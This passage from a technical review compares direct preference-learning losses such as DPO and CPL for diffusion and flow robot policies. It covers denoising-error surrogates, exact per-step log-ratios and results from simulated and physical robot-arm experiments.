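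The log-probabilities that CPL and DPO need are hard to calculate for diffusion and flow policies, which can represent several distinct ways of doing a task. When a diffusion policy removes noise, many sequences of intermediate results can lead to the same action. The action's probability is an integral over all these sequences, which has no closed formula. A flow policy learns a velocity that carries random numbers towards an action. In principle, tracing the flow backwards gives the action's probability, but this is too slow to repeat throughout training.

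The usual substitute is the error in removing noise. For a flow policy, the program mixes the recorded action $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$, where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network $v_\theta$ has to predict the direction from the noise to the action, and its average squared error is

$$\ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\|v_\theta(a_t,t|s)-(a-\epsilon)\|^2\big].$$

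A small error suggests that the policy is likely to produce the action. Wu and colleagues replace the log-ratio in DPO with the implicit reward $r_\theta(s,a) = \tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a)-\ell_\theta(s,a)\big)$, where $\ell_\theta$ is the policy's error and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's error. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weights in IPL and CPL.) Diffusion policies use the same formula, with the error in predicting the noise as $\ell$.

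Using denoising errors in place of log-densities makes it easy to lower the loss in the wrong way. Suppose the reference has an error of 0.20 on both actions and $\beta$ is 3.5, the value Wu and colleagues used. If training changes the errors to 0.15 on the preferred action and 0.30 on the rejected one, the predicted preference rises from 50% to 57%. If it changes them to 0.30 and 0.55, the predicted preference rises to 61%, although the policy has become worse at reproducing both actions. Real log-densities can also fall on both actions, but they always describe a policy whose probabilities add up to 1. Denoising errors don't have to meet that condition, so CPL's convergence proof, which relies on it, does not carry over.

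When Rho and colleagues stabilised DPO for diffusion policies, they capped the rejected sample's contribution at 0.02, with $\beta$ at 1. The rejected sample alone can then raise the predicted preference from 50% to at most 50.5%. The logistic function is nearly linear in this range, far from saturation, so DPO no longer gives much more weight to the pairs that the policy ranks wrongly.

With these corrections, DPO measurably changed a simulated arm's behaviour on three tasks. Rho and colleagues compared it with FDPP, a two-stage method for diffusion policies, and gave each method 50 labelled attempts per round. FDPP also received about 50 unlabelled attempts per round, yet it made no meaningful progress on a task where the arm had to move a can faster. But it changed the behaviour more than DPO did on a task that rewarded a detour. These results don't show that either approach is better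 for diffusion policies in general.

#### Scoring every denoising step

Vatsa and colleagues avoid the substitute, which they consider biased, by treating the whole sequence of denoising steps as the action. Each step draws from a Gaussian distribution with a known formula, so the program can add up exact log-ratios:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{j-1}|a^{j},s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a^{j-1}|a^{j},s)},$$

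where $a^K$ is the initial noise and $a^0$ is the final action. The formula requires the intermediate results from the moment when the robot acted. A diffusion policy can save these during its own attempts, but a recording of a person steering the arm doesn't contain them.

One way to learn from whole attempts is to compare the two actions at each time step separately, assuming that the preferred attempt probably has the better one. This avoids a long sum inside the logistic function and allows training on small batches of steps. But if one attempt is faster, the loss may compare a robot already grasping an object with one still reaching for it. And if a single mistake spoiled an attempt, the comparisons at the other steps are mostly noise.

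Vatsa and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks with correct labels. The table shows how often the robot behaved in the preferred way and how often it completed the task, in percent, before and after training.

| Task | Preferred behaviour, before | After | Success, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20 | 88 | 78 | 88 |
| Pushing blocks | 20 | 68 | 58 | 53 |
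| Sorting blocks | 23 | 38 | 82 | 84 |
| Aligning a box | 82 | 90 | 5 | 12 |
| Stacking blocks | 26 | 52 | 23 | 29 |

These figures come from their loss for unreliable labels, though ordinary DPO did about as well here. The preferred behaviour became more common in all five tasks, and most success rates changed little. The gains were smaller in the aligning and stacking tasks, which used camera images, than in the first two tasks. The images may not be the cause, since the aligning policy already behaved as preferred 82% of the time and rarely completed the task.

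In a separate pushing test, training on 10 pairs of attempts raised the rate of the preferred behaviour to 76%, higher than training on the full dataset did. The difference may be due to chance or settings, but the result suggests that a policy that can already do a task in several ways needs few labels to switch between them.

### Tests on physical robots

The papers that introduced CPL, IPL, DPPO, OPPO and policy-labeled preference learning tested them only in simulation. In 2026, at least two groups trained policies for physical arms from preference data without a reward model, but neither did so by comparing clips from old recordings and fitting a CPL-style loss.

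#### Learning from an operator's corrections

Wu and colleagues taught a two-armed robot to pack cosmetics, put a cap on a pen, insert a USB plug and fill a pencil case. They started from a large flow policy and trained it to imitate 298 to 773 demonstrations per task. An operator then watched the robot and stopped it when it made a mistake. The robot returned to an earlier position, and the operator restored the scene and demonstrated the correct movement by remote control. Each intervention produced a preferred and a rejected recording from the same starting point.

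The recordings soon diverge, so a program calculates a smooth correction from each state on the failed path back towards the operator's path. This gives the loss two actions from the same state, as DPO requires. The researchers repeated this for three rounds. The next table shows success rates in percent with PI0.5 as the starting policy. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with 100 attempts per run.

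| Task | Pairs collected | Cloning the corrections | Comparing whole attempts | Comparing actions in each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing cosmetics | 100 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
| Capping a pen | 161 | 92 | 93 | 99 |
| Inserting a USB plug | 90 | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| Filling a pencil case | 136 | 87 | 90 | 93 |

The method in the fourth column adds up log-ratios over an entire attempt, which makes it the closest to a hardware test of the direct losses for segments. Averaged over these four tasks and the same four with an older starting policy, PI0, it beat cloning by only two points, while comparing actions state by state beat cloning by nearly seven. Wu and colleagues argue that a single label for a whole attempt dilutes the learning signal at each step. But they also say the whole-attempt method lacks their protection against runaway implicit rewards, so the length of the comparison may not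 explain the entire difference.

They isolated the effect of each part of the loss on the cosmetics task, after one round with 40 pairs. They tested the robot with objects in positions seen in the original demonstrations and in areas absent from them.

| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13 | 5 |
| Cloning alone | 90 | 75 |
| DPO and cloning | 87 | 70 |
| DPO and penalty on implicit rewards | 88 | 81 |
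| All three | 94 | 91 |

Plain DPO ruined a working policy. During training, the preferred action's implicit reward fell to the order of −100, which at the settings used means its denoising error rose by about 57. Adding cloning prevented the collapse, but the policy still did slightly worse than with cloning alone. The rejected actions helped only when the penalty that keeps implicit rewards near zero was added, and they helped most in new positions. This is the strongest hardware evidence here that direct losses can help a large policy, and that the standard loss is unsafe to use unmodified.

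The experiment provides less evidence about learning from people's choices, because the preferred action was always based on an operator's demonstration. A laboratory that turns to comparisons may not have demonstrations.

#### Learning from selected attempts

Rho and colleagues came closer to that situation. They first trained a single arm to place a cube on a plate by cloning 100 demonstrations. The robot then made 30 or 50 attempts per round, and they selected the ones that best matched a preference. Choosing 20 of 50 attempts implies up to 600 pairwise comparisons.

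Their method, PrefPI, trains the policy to imitate the selected attempts when it receives a special instruction, and all successful attempts when it doesn't. This training uses no contrastive loss. When the robot acts, it amplifies the difference between its predictions with and without the instruction at each denoising step. This can push the behaviour beyond anything in the selected attempts.

After three rounds and 150 attempts in total, the arm lifted the cube to 19.8 cm on its way to the plate, up from 10.7 cm. When speed was preferred, 150 attempts over five rounds reduced the time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The robot also learned to throw the cube about 4.5 times as far. Success rates stayed above 90% in most rounds.

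These are large changes from few labels, but height, time and distance are easy to measure, so an engineer could have written a reward for each. The method also needs new attempts after every round, because it gradually moves the policy into behaviour that the earlier recordings don't contain. In simulation, pushing the policy further lowered the success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points on some tasks, and on one task with very uniform starting behaviour the rate fell to about 30%. A laboratory using this approach on a physical arm would have to watch for these failures as the movements become less like those in the earlier recordings.
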